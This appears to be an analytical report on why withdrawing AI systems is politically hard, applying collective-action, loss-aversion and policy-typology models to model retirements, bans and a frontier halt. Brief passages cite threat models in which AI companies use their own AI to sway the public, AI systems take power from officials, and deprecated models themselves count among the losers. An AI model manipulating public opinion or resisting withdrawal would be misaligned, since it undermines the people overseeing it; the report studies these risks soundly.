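# Concentrated Losses and Diffuse Benefits in the Politics of Withdrawing AI

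## What withdrawing AI means, and who gains and loses

Withdrawing an AI system means ending its use or development. A company withdraws a model when it switches off an old version of its chatbot. A welfare agency does so when it drops software that flags people for fraud, and a legislature does so when it outlaws a whole kind of use, such as companion chatbots for children. Governments would withdraw AI on the largest scale if they agreed to halt frontier development, the training of models more capable than any that exist. Some researchers call withdrawal abandonment or cancellation.

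Political scientists have long suspected that ending something is harder than starting it, because the losses are concentrated and the benefits are diffuse. Concentrated losses fall heavily on a few people or firms, while diffuse benefits are spread so thinly over many people that each has little at stake. For AI, the argument would be that a withdrawal immediately hurts a few organised groups, which know what they stand to lose and fight it. It helps many more people a little, later, and perhaps not at all, and they mostly do not know they would gain, so the system stays. If that is right, a government that came to regard an AI system as dangerous might fail to remove it even if most of the public supported removal.

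### Where the claim comes from

Pierson (1996) gave the argument its classic form in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, which explains why welfare programmes had survived two decades of pressure to cut them. He wrote that a cut imposes "tangible losses on concentrated groups of voters in return for diffuse and uncertain gains". People with much at stake have good reason to organise, and they often already belong to associations that tell them how a new policy will affect them. Someone with little at stake does better to leave the effort to others and enjoy the result, which economists call free riding.

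Voters make the reformer's task harder because they react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, which psychologists call loss aversion. Status quo bias is a related preference for the present arrangement simply because it is the present one. Both give an AI system already in use an advantage that a proposed system lacks.

The "few" in this argument can number in the millions. One of Pierson's examples is the American Association of Retired People, which had 28 million members by the late 1980s, and he cites an estimate that in many countries almost half the electorate drew income from the welfare state. Their losses count as concentrated because each person has a large stake. Pierson also stressed that these groups grew up around existing programmes, so each programme created its own defenders.

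Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, applies that last point to AI, and economists have formally modeled similar arguments. Regulators learn what harm a technology does mostly by watching people use it, but use makes the industry grow, and growth gives it political power. A larger industry employs more voters in more electoral districts, and has more money and perhaps more public sympathy. By the time a policymaker knows what should be withdrawn, she may no longer have the power to withdraw it. Callander offers no data on AI, but cites as a precedent the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American election cycle.

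Campaigners make the same complaint more bluntly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and says that one side "turns up organised at every stage". These are failures to regulate AI, not to withdraw it, though the same lobbies would probably take part in both fights.

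### Four levels of withdrawal

The claim lumps together decisions that differ a good deal in who pays and who benefits.

| Withdrawal | Who loses, and when | Who gains, and when | How certain the gain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring one model | Users attached to it and researchers who study it, on the day it closes | The developer, which frees computing capacity, at once; users whom the model would have harmed, over time | High for the developer, lower for users |
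| Removing a system from an institution | The agency or firm that runs it, its supplier, and staff who rely on it, within months | People whom the system would have judged wrongly, from the next decision onwards | Fairly high where past errors are on record |
| Banning a class of uses | Every supplier and customer for that use, from the date of the ban | People whom the use would have harmed, over years | Depends on how many obey the ban |
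| Halting frontier development | Developers, their investors and their suppliers, at once; people whom better models would have helped, later | Potentially everyone, through a lower chance of catastrophe, at an unknown date | Very uncertain |

Developers routinely retire individual models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires Claude models to free capacity for new releases. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, about a model retired on 5 January 2026, lists those who lose as users who value a particular model, researchers, and possibly the models themselves. Such losses can be intense and fall on very few people. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model daily, according to company figures reported in *Fortune* (Quiroz-Gutierrez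 2026). They still protested, and earlier complaints from paying subscribers had led OpenAI to bring the model back once before.

When an institution withdraws AI, the people who gain may be those with the most at stake. Michigan's unemployment-insurance system, MiDAS, wrongly accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) found that officials adopted the practice easily, but undoing it took nine years of outside intervention. The paper proposes as a general rule that reversal costs about ten times as much as adoption, and it found no case in its collection where ordinary management had reversed such a change at comparable cost. The full cost of reversal was observable only for MiDAS, so the multiple should be treated as a hypothesis. The case also fits poorly with the standard claim that the benefits of withdrawal are diffuse,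 because the victims were identifiable and each had a great deal to gain. The system still outlasted their complaints for years, which suggests that an institution can be slow to withdraw software for reasons that have little to do with scattered beneficiaries.

A ban on a class of uses hits many suppliers at once, which gives them a reason to join forces. It also affects users who had built part of their lives around the product. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma attached to romantic relationships with AI, and such people would be among the losers from a ban on companion chatbots. The paper also warns that the more value is sacrificed by limiting what AI may decide without a human, the stronger the incentive to get round the limit. Countries that decline to join a ban would also pick up business that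 the others give up. The public's gain from a ban therefore depends on how widely it is followed, while a law-abiding firm bears its loss regardless.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the most detailed account of a halt to frontier development. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would help developers get around the limit. People could keep using existing models as long as those were safe enough to leave running, so the immediate losses would fall largely on developers, their suppliers, and investors who have paid for data centres on the assumption that progress will continue. Once someone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett argues, governments would have to police the use of models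 as well as their training. If they could not trust their monitoring equipment, they might have to power chips down altogether, and ordinary users would lose their tools too.

### What ordinary users would lose

Withdrawing AI would cause losses far beyond a few firms. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users in March 2026 and kept 1,908 responses. They asked each person whether they would give up all tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month in return for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share refusing at each amount traces out a demand curve, and the area under it, cut off at $500, gives the average compensation a user would need, which was $124.50 a month. For about 115 million adult users, that comes to roughly $172 billion a year.

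The median user, however, would give up every such tool for a month for about $11.40, while 12% turned down even $500. Each respondent saw only one amount, so the 12% figure must come from the roughly one-seventh of the sample who were offered $500, fewer than 300 people. Taken at face value, it still implies that nearly 14 million American adults are strongly attached to these tools. For most users the loss would be as small as the benefits that the theory calls diffuse, but for a minority it would be large. A survey of individuals cannot settle whether that minority would act together.

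The estimate calls for caution because the choice was hypothetical, the sample came from an online panel, and a month is short. The economists asked what people would accept to give the tools up, which usually yields a higher figure than asking what they would pay to get them. This is the right question for a withdrawal, since users already have the tools, but the answers partly reflect loss aversion. The total also leaves out harms such as digital addiction or the loss of expertise, which a withdrawal might aim to prevent.

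None of the four levels, in its ordinary form, would take away all AI. Respondents used 2.6 AI products on average, and the economists found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that most people would lose little by switching if one model were retired. The survey measures something closer to the worst case, in which governments shut down existing models as well as halting new ones.

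### Why the gains are hard to see

When a harm is prevented, nobody can identify the people who were spared. If an agency switches off a faulty fraud detector, the people it accused last year have letters, debts and perhaps a lawyer, but the people it would have accused next year never learn that they escaped. They cannot form an association, and no politician can expect their thanks.

Diffuse harms are also hard to fight while they are happening. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of how people challenge AI systems, notes that clear responsibility lets those affected direct their demands at someone, whereas harms that accumulate across many companies appear harder to contest. Its cases include lawsuits over harm to teenagers from the chatbot service Character.AI. Public-interest groups coordinated several similar suits, and the company made structural changes to its service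 while the cases were still running. A campaign against an AI system is in a much stronger position after harm has occurred, when there are identifiable plaintiffs and a company to sue, as there were in these cases.

The difficulty is greatest for frontier development, because the benefit is a change in the probability of an event that may never occur. Barnett concedes that nobody knows a model's capabilities before developers train it, or how many untracked chips would be too many, and he thinks governments may recognise a threshold only after passing it. Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest that gradual loss of human influence could cause kinds of harm that people cannot easily imagine in advance. Both conclude that governments should act early, but a sceptical voter could conclude from the same uncertainty that they should not.

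Some of the losses from a halt are speculative too. A medical discovery that a better model would have led to has no identifiable patients either, and Barnett remarks that AI companies may claim such benefits long before any appear. The asymmetry between the losses and benefits of a halt is therefore much weaker for AI's promised benefits than for present jobs, investments and habits.

### Dependence and company influence

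Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how reversible each one is. Of the two that concern domestic politics, he rates societal dependence and public support for AI as "difficult" to reverse, and the influence of AI companies as "reversible".

He argues that the most visible losses from restraint grow as the economy, the armed forces and daily life come to depend on AI. Voters may also come to like AI because it takes over dangerous work, contributes to medicine or keeps them company, though job losses and criminal misuse could turn opinion against it. He expects AI companies to gain money and political influence, and to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. He adds that they select leaders who believe in the technology and stand to profit from it, and that they may use their own AI systems to sway the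 public.

These are reasons to expect both groups to obstruct withdrawal. Barnett gives no separate argument for rating dependence harder to undo than company influence. The most likely reason is that companies gain influence through donations, lobbying and persuasion, which a government can restrict and a scandal can discredit, whereas ending dependence would cause real losses even if nobody lobbied. His table makes this contrast less clear, because he marks each development as making the effects of the other worse. If a government does not curb company influence this year, that influence may create dependence that the government cannot undo later. Still, his ratings imply that the many people who depend on AI are a more lasting obstacle than the few companies that the standard claim emphasizes.

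Kulveit and colleagues describe how such dependence could build up without anyone planning it. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that hand decisions to machines, and states face the same pressure from one another. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, so human skills start to decline before AI has fully replaced them. An office that has let its claims assessors go, for example, cannot simply turn off the software. Strikes lose force when an employer can use AI labour, and boycotts lose force as human consumers account for less of the economy. On this account, withdrawal becomes harder while the public becomes less able to demand it. Lobbying would speed this process but is not necessary for it.

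This is an argument about incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure human influence but supply no measurements. The closest measure of personal attachment is the American survey, in which the median compensation rose from $3.40 in July 2025 to $11.40 in March 2026. The same team has since repeated the exercise for *What is generative AI worth?*, a running tally from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. By July 2026 the yearly total had reached $183 billion, but only because there were more users, as the value that individuals placed on the tools had fallen slightly since March.

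Three other accounts compete with the claim. The first is that diffuse interests often win, because organisers can assemble them into coalitions. Qureshi describes one such coalition around Encode, a small advocacy group that has brought together conservatives, bereaved mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers. The second is that AI's opponents may turn out to be the best-organised groups. ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* raises this possibility when it discusses spreading protests against data centres and the political force of even modest job losses. The third is that rivalry between states matters more than any lobby, because a government that slows down alone risks falling behind.

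## What formal models predict

The claim that concentrated losses block withdrawal rests on a theory of when people organise, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Later models either extend his argument or dispute one of its steps.

### Olson's argument

A law that would benefit many people applies to everyone once it passes, so those who did nothing to help benefit as much as those who campaigned. Each person therefore has reason to weigh her effort only against the difference it makes to herself. This free riding does not require apathy or ignorance, since someone can badly want the law and still reasonably decide that staying at home will not affect whether it passes.

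Free riding gets worse as the group grows. In a group of three, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough that she would pay for the whole effort herself, but in a group of three million, nobody would notice if she stopped contributing. If the benefit is a fixed sum, each share also shrinks as the group grows. Olson concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Esteban and Ray (2001) quote this line in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* before disputing it. They also cite an earlier version by the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who imagined a measure that took one franc from each of a thousand people and gave the thousand francs to one man. Pareto thought the man would fight hard for the measure and the thousand would resist it weakly.

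Some large groups do organise, and Olson attributed this to selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union may make membership a condition of holding a job. A medical association can offer its members a journal and help with malpractice suits. People join for these reasons, and the organisation spends part of their dues on lobbying. A campaign to withdraw an AI system rarely has anything similar to offer, because a fairer welfare office or a safer world benefits members and non-members alike.

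Olson assumed that people mostly weigh their own costs and benefits, and experiments cast some doubt on this. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes laboratory groups of up to 100 people, in which each person's contribution made almost no difference to the outcome. The groups still provided a shared benefit much as small groups did. However, an electorate is far larger, and nobody was lobbying against these groups.

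### Five firms against 200 million adults

The effect can be strong. Suppose that withdrawing an AI system would cost five firms $10 billion each and give 200 million adults $400 each. The firms would lose $50 billion and the public would gain $80 billion, a net gain to society of $30 billion.

If lobbying can change the odds that the government goes ahead, a shift of one percentage point is worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, to a firm, and 1% of $400, or $4, to an adult. If a campaign that shifts the odds by one point costs $60 million, any of the five firms would profit from paying for it alone. The same shift is worth $800 million to the adults together, and they could fund a rival campaign for 30 cents each. But an adult who gives $10 to that campaign shifts the odds by one six-millionth of a point, which is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a cent to her.

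The firms free ride too. Each ignores the $400 million that a one-point shift is worth to the other four, so they spend less than they would as a single company. This hardly helps the public, because one firm's stake is enough to pay for a serious campaign.

Adults can also vote, which takes little effort. In a referendum on this system alone, 200 million well-informed adults would easily outvote the firms' employees. But ordinary elections cover many issues at once, and a voter with so little at stake has as little reason to study an AI system as to campaign against it.

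The $400 may itself be the expected value of a small reduction in risk. Suppose the system exposes each adult to a 1% chance of losing $40,000, and withdrawal removes that risk. The expected gain is still $400 each, but people who treat a 1% chance as zero will believe they gain nothing. If everyone does this, the public's $80 billion gain has no political influence, while the firms still fight to avoid losing $50 billion. Even a referendum might fail, because any small inconvenience from withdrawal would outweigh a benefit that voters see as zero. The gains people perceive fall below the firms' losses once more than 75 million of the 200 million adults ignore the risk.

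The politics also depend on whether adults face this risk separately or together. If they face it separately, keeping the system would cost about two million of them $40,000 each, and those victims could later sue or organise. If a single disaster would hit all 200 million, there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of an $8 trillion loss. The expected loss is $80 billion either way. Supporters of a halt to frontier development are mostly worried about shared disasters, so they cannot expect earlier victims to make the case for them.

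### Wilson's four kinds of politics

In the example, the people who would gain from withdrawal are too scattered to organise, but this is not always so. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and their benefits are concentrated or diffuse, which gives four combinations. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* stresses that he meant costs and benefits as people perceive them. The table places the four levels of withdrawal in his scheme.

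| | Concentrated costs | Diffuse costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Diffuse benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: banning a class of uses; halting frontier development | Majoritarian politics: halting frontier development and shutting down existing models, once most people depend on AI |
| **Concentrated benefits** | Interest-group politics: removing a system from an institution, when the people it harms know who they are | Client politics: retiring one model |

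Retiring a model is usually client politics, because the developer saves money and most users can switch easily. Retiring GPT-4o was closer to interest-group politics, because its few remaining daily users cared enough to protest. Removing a system from an institution sets its operator and supplier against the people the system misjudges. If those people do not yet know it will misjudge them, the benefits are diffuse and the politics are entrepreneurial again.

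Bans and halts fall in the entrepreneurial cell of Wilson's typology, where he thought a policy needs a skilled advocate who can win over people not yet paying attention. Stanford University's course material *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lists closing loopholes as an example of entrepreneurial politics and work on rivers and harbours as an example of client politics.

*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson 1980) points out that Wilson's categories describe a change in policy, so adopting a system and withdrawing it can belong to different categories. When a government buys AI software, the supplier gains a great deal and each taxpayer pays a little, which is client politics. Withdrawing the software is entrepreneurial politics, because the supplier loses a great deal while each taxpayer saves a little. Supporters of withdrawal would therefore face a harder task than the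 people who brought the system in.

Wilson did not think organised interests always win. According to Contemporary Thinkers, his scheme usefully countered that assumption, and entrepreneurial politics proved unexpectedly powerful in the United States between 1966 and 1994. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined*, a set of University of Utah course notes, warns that the scheme is not a robust theory for predicting outcomes. It is even harder to use for AI, because the perceived losses from withdrawing a system can spread quickly as more people come to rely on it. A halt that hurts a few developers this year might hurt most voters in five years if governments also had to shut down existing models.

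### When larger groups win

Olson's argument shows that each member of a large group does less, but it does not follow that the group as a whole does less. A million people who each write one letter may achieve more than five people who work full time.

Esteban and Ray modeled this idea. In their model, several groups compete for a decision that only one of them can win, and a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort by all groups. Each member chooses how much to contribute, taking everyone else's contribution as given. Whether larger groups do better depends on how the prize is divided among members and how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as a member contributes more.

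Some benefits do not shrink for each member as the group grows. A 10% tariff, for example, protects each domestic producer equally, however many there are. An extra $1 billion for Medicare gives each patient less when there are more patients. Let *θ* be the part of each member's benefit that does not shrink, from 0 for a fixed pot of money to 1 for a fully shared benefit. Let *α* be the percentage by which the burden of the next unit of effort rises when a person's total effort rises by 1%. If *α* is 0, the hundredth hour is as burdensome as the first, while if *α* is 1, doubling one's effort doubles the burden of the next hour.

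Esteban and Ray prove that a larger group has at least as good a chance of winning whenever *θ* ≥ 1 − *α*, where *θ* is the shared fraction of the benefit and *α* measures how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. If *α* is 1 or more, this is true even when the benefit is a fixed pot of money. If the benefit is fully shared, any rise in marginal cost is enough. Olson's result, that larger groups do worse, is guaranteed for groups of every size only when the pot is fixed and the marginal cost is constant. When marginal cost rises steeply, small contributions are very easy to make, so a large group can collect a lot of effort in small amounts.

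The formal models give every group the same prize and vary only group size. But their equations still work when the stakes differ, so they can be applied to the five firms and 200 million adults. If *α* is 1 for everyone, the adults win 56% of the time, because the side with the larger total stake has the better chance. If *α* is 0.5, the firms win 99.6% of the time, and if it is close to 0, they are almost certain to win.

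The 56% figure assumes, unrealistically, that the cost of effort rises in the same way for a corporation as for a citizen. Under that assumption, a firm's last dollar of lobbying is about 32 million times as burdensome to it as an adult's last dollar is to her. Large firms can draw on profits and credit, so the burden of each additional dollar should barely rise for them. Esteban and Ray themselves note that rich groups tend to give money, while poorer groups give time, which is limited to 24 hours a day. They expect lobbies of the rich to be narrow and small, and lobbies of the poor to be large. Their objection is therefore strongest where both sides depend on volunteers, and weaker for AI, where one side has a great deal of money.

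AI may also change how hard it is to campaign. If a campaigner can use AI to draft ten thousand letters almost as easily as one, each additional letter is hardly more of a burden than the last, and the predicted result moves back towards Olson's. Whether this would favour companies or citizens also depends on whether officials still take notice of letters that take no effort to write.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, give a different reason why a larger group can have an advantage. If the cost of achieving something hardly depends on how many people benefit, a larger group is more likely to succeed because it is more likely to include a critical mass of committed people with resources. Passing a law that withdraws an AI system costs about the same whether it protects one million people or 200 million. In the invented example, if one adult in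 20,000 gave $10,000, the campaign would have $100 million, which is as much as a one-point shift is worth to a firm. This suggests that supporters of withdrawal should focus on finding a few thousand unusually committed people and worry less about persuading everyone to give a little.

### Why a majority can reject a change that would help it

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show in *Resistance to Reform* that voters may reject a change that would benefit most of them, even when nobody lobbies and every voter is rational.

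Suppose 100 people vote on whether to ban a certain use of AI. Of these, 49 know that they would gain 1 unit each. Among the other 51, 20 would gain 1 and 31 would lose 1, but none of them knows which group they are in. Each of the 51 therefore has an expected loss of about 0.22 units and votes against the ban, which fails 51 to 49. The ban would have benefited 69 of the 100 voters and produced a net gain of 38 units, and it would have passed 69 to 31 if all of them had known how it would affect them.

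Now suppose a court imposes the ban anyway. Voters learn whether they gained or lost, and when someone proposes repeal, the 69 who gained vote to keep the ban and the 31 who lost vote to end it. The electorate that rejected the ban now keeps it, although no one's preferences have changed.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to approve a change that hurts most of them. In one of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 90% of voters do not know how they would fare, and their average expected gain is slightly positive, so everyone votes yes. Once 70% of the population find that they have lost, they can repeal the change. But when voters wrongly reject a change, nobody learns how they would have fared, so they go on rejecting it. This asymmetry favours the status quo.

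Their main evidence is that authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policy. Companies and agencies have often introduced AI systems in a similar way, without asking the public. If people had voted on these systems in advance, uncertainty about who would lose might have counted against AI, but once AI is in place, uncertainty about who would gain from withdrawing it helps to keep it there.

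Uncertain voters have little reason to trust a promise of compensation. In the example, the 69 who gain could pay each of the 31 losers 1 unit and still keep about 0.55 each, but after the vote they could break their promise and outvote the 31. People also will not pay to adapt to a ban they expect to be temporary. An agency that expects to get its software back in two years has little reason to rehire claims assessors. Trial moratoria have this problem, even though a trial would show people whether they gain.

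Fernandez and Rodrik make several assumptions that may not hold for AI, including that repealing a change restores the old position. Withdrawing AI may not do so if human skills have declined in the meantime, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, adds that organisations which replace staff with AI also lose institutional memory. His paper is conceptual and presents no new data, but if he is right, the number of losers from a withdrawal would grow from 31 with each year that an organisation waited.

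The models also assume that people learn from experience whether they have gained. In a 2025 trial that Rohde cites, the research organisation METR found that experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge whether a technology has helped them.

This matters most for a halt to frontier development. The 31 losers would see what they had lost, while those who gained would see only that no disaster had happened, which might have been true without the halt. Suppose the 20 who gained without expecting to do not notice, and do not vote on repeal. If 19 of the original 49 supporters also lost interest and stayed home, the losers would win by 31 to 30 and the halt would end. Fernandez and Rodrik's reason for expecting a change to become secure would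 no longer apply.

### Voters who dislike losing what they have

Alesina and Passarelli (2019), in *Loss Aversion in Politics*, give voters a special attachment to the status quo that Fernandez and Rodrik's voters lack. In the 2019 model, voters choose how much of a policy to have, and more of it brings more benefits and more costs. Each voter compares every proposal with the status quo and gives extra weight to any benefit she would lose or any new cost she would bear.

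Suppose voters weigh losses twice as heavily as gains (a loss-aversion coefficient of 2). A voter thinks that withdrawing a system would spare her $150 of harm and cost her $100 of convenience. She would vote to withdraw it if she weighed gains and losses equally, but the $100 loss feels like $200, so she votes to keep it. She will support withdrawal only if the system's harm to her is more than twice its benefit, and will support bringing a withdrawn system back only if its benefit is more than twice its harm. Everyone in between prefers whatever is already in place. If the median voter is among them, the policy stays as it is until some event shifts opinion far enough.

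Loss aversion also makes a withdrawal harder to reverse. Once people are used to life without the system, restoring it would give the same voter $100 of convenience and $150 of harm, which now feels like $300, so she would firmly oppose it. Even a voter who would suffer only $80 of harm would vote against restoring the system, because the harm would feel like $160. Without loss aversion, she would have chosen the system. Alesina and Passarelli call this the political endowment effect. They think it may explain why most Americans opposed the Affordable Care Act when Congress passed it in 2010 but supported it by the time Donald Trump tried to repeal it in 2017.

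The model also implies that policies become entrenched. If two countries have identical voters but one starts with very little AI and the other with a great deal, the first may vote to use more and the second to use less. The second will still end up with more AI than the first, because loss aversion makes both stop short of where they would otherwise settle. Political parties can strengthen this effect. When a party wins an election and changes the status quo, voters grow attached to the new policy, and the opposing party has to move closer to that policy to win. A government that lets AI spread quickly might therefore change what its opponents can propose.

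In Alesina and Passarelli's model, young voters resist change less than older ones because they feel the loss once and have longer to enjoy the results. A voter who will live through two periods behaves as if the extra weight on losses were half as large. But the model treats the young and the old as otherwise identical, which may be wrong for AI. If young people rely on AI more, they could oppose withdrawal most strongly.

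The models' simplest assumption is that everyone is equally averse to losses, but Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues found that about half of Americans are loss tolerant. A more important problem is that the status quo is unclear for a technology that changes every few months. If voters think of it as the AI models they already use, a halt to frontier development takes nothing from them, and loss aversion should make them wary of more powerful models. If they already count on next year's improvements, as investors probably do, a halt feels like a loss. Supporters of a halt therefore have good reason to describe it as keeping what people already have. A 2015 version of the paper by Alesina and Passarelli found that loss-averse voters are less attached to the status quo when outcomes are uncertain. This would help a halt only if voters thought continuing was the risky choice.

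### When AI's opponents are better organised

So far the firms that make AI have been the organised side. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that the best-organised groups may be the ones that AI threatens. He lists schools and universities, health care, financial services, lawyers, media companies and other white-collar professions, and says that together they include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central AI regulator would give them all one place to lobby for rules that slow AI development or make AI products less useful, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's work.

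If Ball is right, the invented example can run in reverse. Suppose that banning AI from giving legal and medical advice would protect $40,000 of income for each of one million professionals and cost 200 million adults $300 each in higher fees. The professionals would keep $40 billion and the public would lose $60 billion, a net loss of $20 billion. But a one-percentage-point change in the probability that the ban passes is worth $400 to each professional and only $3 to each adult. Professionals also have Olson's selective incentives, because many already pay dues to associations that offer them insurance, training or legal help. In Wilson's terms this ban is client politics, because the benefits of withdrawal are concentrated and its costs are diffuse.

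Ball wants private bodies to certify AI developers in place of a central regulator, so this argument supports his proposal. He also concedes that AI companies could hold great power over politics and regulation, and that professions have a legitimate right to defend their interests. He does not estimate how the two sides compare, and he discusses obstacles to AI in general rather than withdrawing systems that people already use. His list also assumes that whole professions see AI as a threat. A hospital that saves money with AI and a radiologist who fears for her job are in the same industry but may lobby on opposite sides.

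Some evidence suggests that losing income is not enough for a group to block a technology. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) note that the Luddites, skilled weavers put out of work by machines, failed to stop mechanisation, and that economic losers have rarely blocked a major change. A group strong enough to block a technology could usually do better by allowing it and taxing the proceeds. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the groups that block a technology are those that have political power and fear the technology will take it away.

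In one model, a monopolist who holds political power must decide whether to block a rival with better technology. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that staying in power is worth 100, the old technology earns 10, blocking the new one costs 15, and taxing it would bring in 20 if he stays in power. If he has a 90% chance of keeping power either way, blocking is worth 90 + 10 − 15 = 85 and allowing the technology is worth 90% of 120, or 108, so he allows it. If the new technology would cut his chance of keeping power to 60%, allowing it is worth only 72, less than the 85 from blocking, so he blocks it.

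Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why railways spread unevenly. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany had 5,856 km, while the Russian empire had 501 km. Landowners in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power as industry grew. Landed elites in Russia and Austria-Hungary opposed industry because they feared it would bring political upheaval. Acemoglu and Robinson say their explanation of why the threat differed between countries is speculative.

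If they are right, the professions Ball discusses may obstruct AI less than he fears. Lawyers and doctors who expect to keep their influence over licensing could do better by taking a share of AI's profits than by stopping it. A rule requiring a licensed human to review AI output would give them that share, because a professional would collect a fee for every use. Professions might therefore lobby for rules that make AI more expensive, and lose interest once those rules had secured their income.

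Under the model, politicians and officials might also support withdrawal if they come to believe that AI companies, or AI systems themselves, will take power from them. The model assumes that they would see the threat in time, but Callander's argument that the industry's political power grows as people use its products implies that they may see it only after losing the ability to act. A later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2002), also found that elites tend to block change only when their power is threatened and political competition is limited. This route to withdrawal is therefore less likely in a democracy where parties compete hard for office.

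Foreign rivals also make a government less likely to block AI. Acemoglu and Robinson find that external threats can reduce an elite's incentive to block a technology, and Russia's rulers changed their policy on industry after losing the Crimean War. A government that fears AI may still allow it if it fears a rival's AI more.

Governments considering a halt have a collective action problem of their own, because a lower risk of catastrophe would also protect states that refused to join. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of his review with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) explains that cooperation is easier when a group can exclude people who do not contribute from the benefit. However, few states could train frontier models in the near future, and Olson expected small groups whose members each have a large stake to cooperate much better than large groups. His argument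 is more encouraging about an agreement among those states than about a campaign by 200 million adults. It leaves out the advantage that a state could gain by continuing while its rivals stopped, which might be large enough to keep any state from stopping first.

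## What experiments show about losses and the status quo

In Alesina and Passarelli's model, voters resist withdrawal because they weigh losses more heavily than gains. Psychologists and economists have tested for four decades how strongly people prefer what they already have, and a few have run similar tests on serving politicians.

### The advantage of being there already

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 business and public-policy students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions, each of which came in several versions. In one version of an investment decision, a student inherited money from a great-uncle and had to choose among four investments. In another, the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and the student could leave it there or switch at almost no cost. A student who cared only about the investments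 would have answered both versions the same way.

In a question about investing an inheritance, 32% of students chose municipal bonds in the neutral version, which mentioned no existing investment. That share was 47% when the inheritance was already in bonds and 21% when it was in something else. Another question asked how a highway safety commission should split its budget between safer cars and safer roads. When the question mentioned no existing split, 18% of students wanted to spend 70% on cars, but 52% did when 70% was the current share. Those two figures come from groups of 28 and 48 students, so they are imprecise. Still, in 46 of 66 cases, an option was most popular as the status quo, less popular in the neutral version, and least popular when another option was the status quo.

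From the pooled answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option chosen by half of people in a neutral setting would be chosen by 59% if it were the status quo. An option with 39% neutral support would still narrowly win as the status quo. They describe this as a metaphor for elections and do not claim to predict real ones. If the same figures held for a vote on withdrawing an AI system, about 61% of legislators would have to prefer withdrawal on its merits for it to pass.

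The status quo bias was weaker when people had a strong preference, and its relative size grew with the number of options. With four equally popular options, the one already in place would get 38.5% of the choices and each of the others 20.5%. A legislature that debates several replacements for an AI system may therefore favor the existing system more than a legislature that only votes on whether to keep it.

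The status quo influenced the students' answers but did not determine them. In one question, they played a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and its farmers. The previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet, depending on the version. On average, the students gave it 153,000, 183,000 and 200,000 respectively. The gap between the highest and lowest allocations shrank by about three-quarters, from 200,000 acre-feet to 47,000.

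Samuelson and Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in real decisions. In 1986, 31% of Harvard's longer-standing employees had the university's traditional Blue Cross/Blue Shield health plan, compared with 9.8% of those who enrolled that year. The plan was more popular with older employees, but the gap between new and longer-standing employees appeared in every age group. Fewer than 4% of employees switched plans in a typical year, and they would have had to switch more than ten times as often to bring the two groups close together.

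Some of this loyalty was sensible, since changing plans could mean changing doctors. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield offered a cheaper version that let members keep their doctors, 466 people switched to it in the first year, far more than switched to any unfamiliar plan. This suggests that an agency would find it easier to replace an AI system with something that preserves what its staff value than to remove it and offer nothing similar.

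Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the 1988 questions, first with 311 American participants and then with 316. They registered their plans in advance and judged that the 1988 groups had been too small to measure the effects precisely. The bias reappeared in the questions about the safety budget, investments and a choice of jobs, but they found little or no sign of it in the question about the colour of a new car.

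Xiao and colleagues suggest that the car was different because changing the colour costs nothing and the buyer knows exactly what she will get. In the other questions, participants could imagine drawbacks and risks that the question did not mention. If that is right, some of what looks like bias is ordinary caution. Withdrawing AI also has drawbacks and uncertain results, so we should expect people to hesitate even if they have no irrational attachment to the status quo.

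### How much more losses weigh

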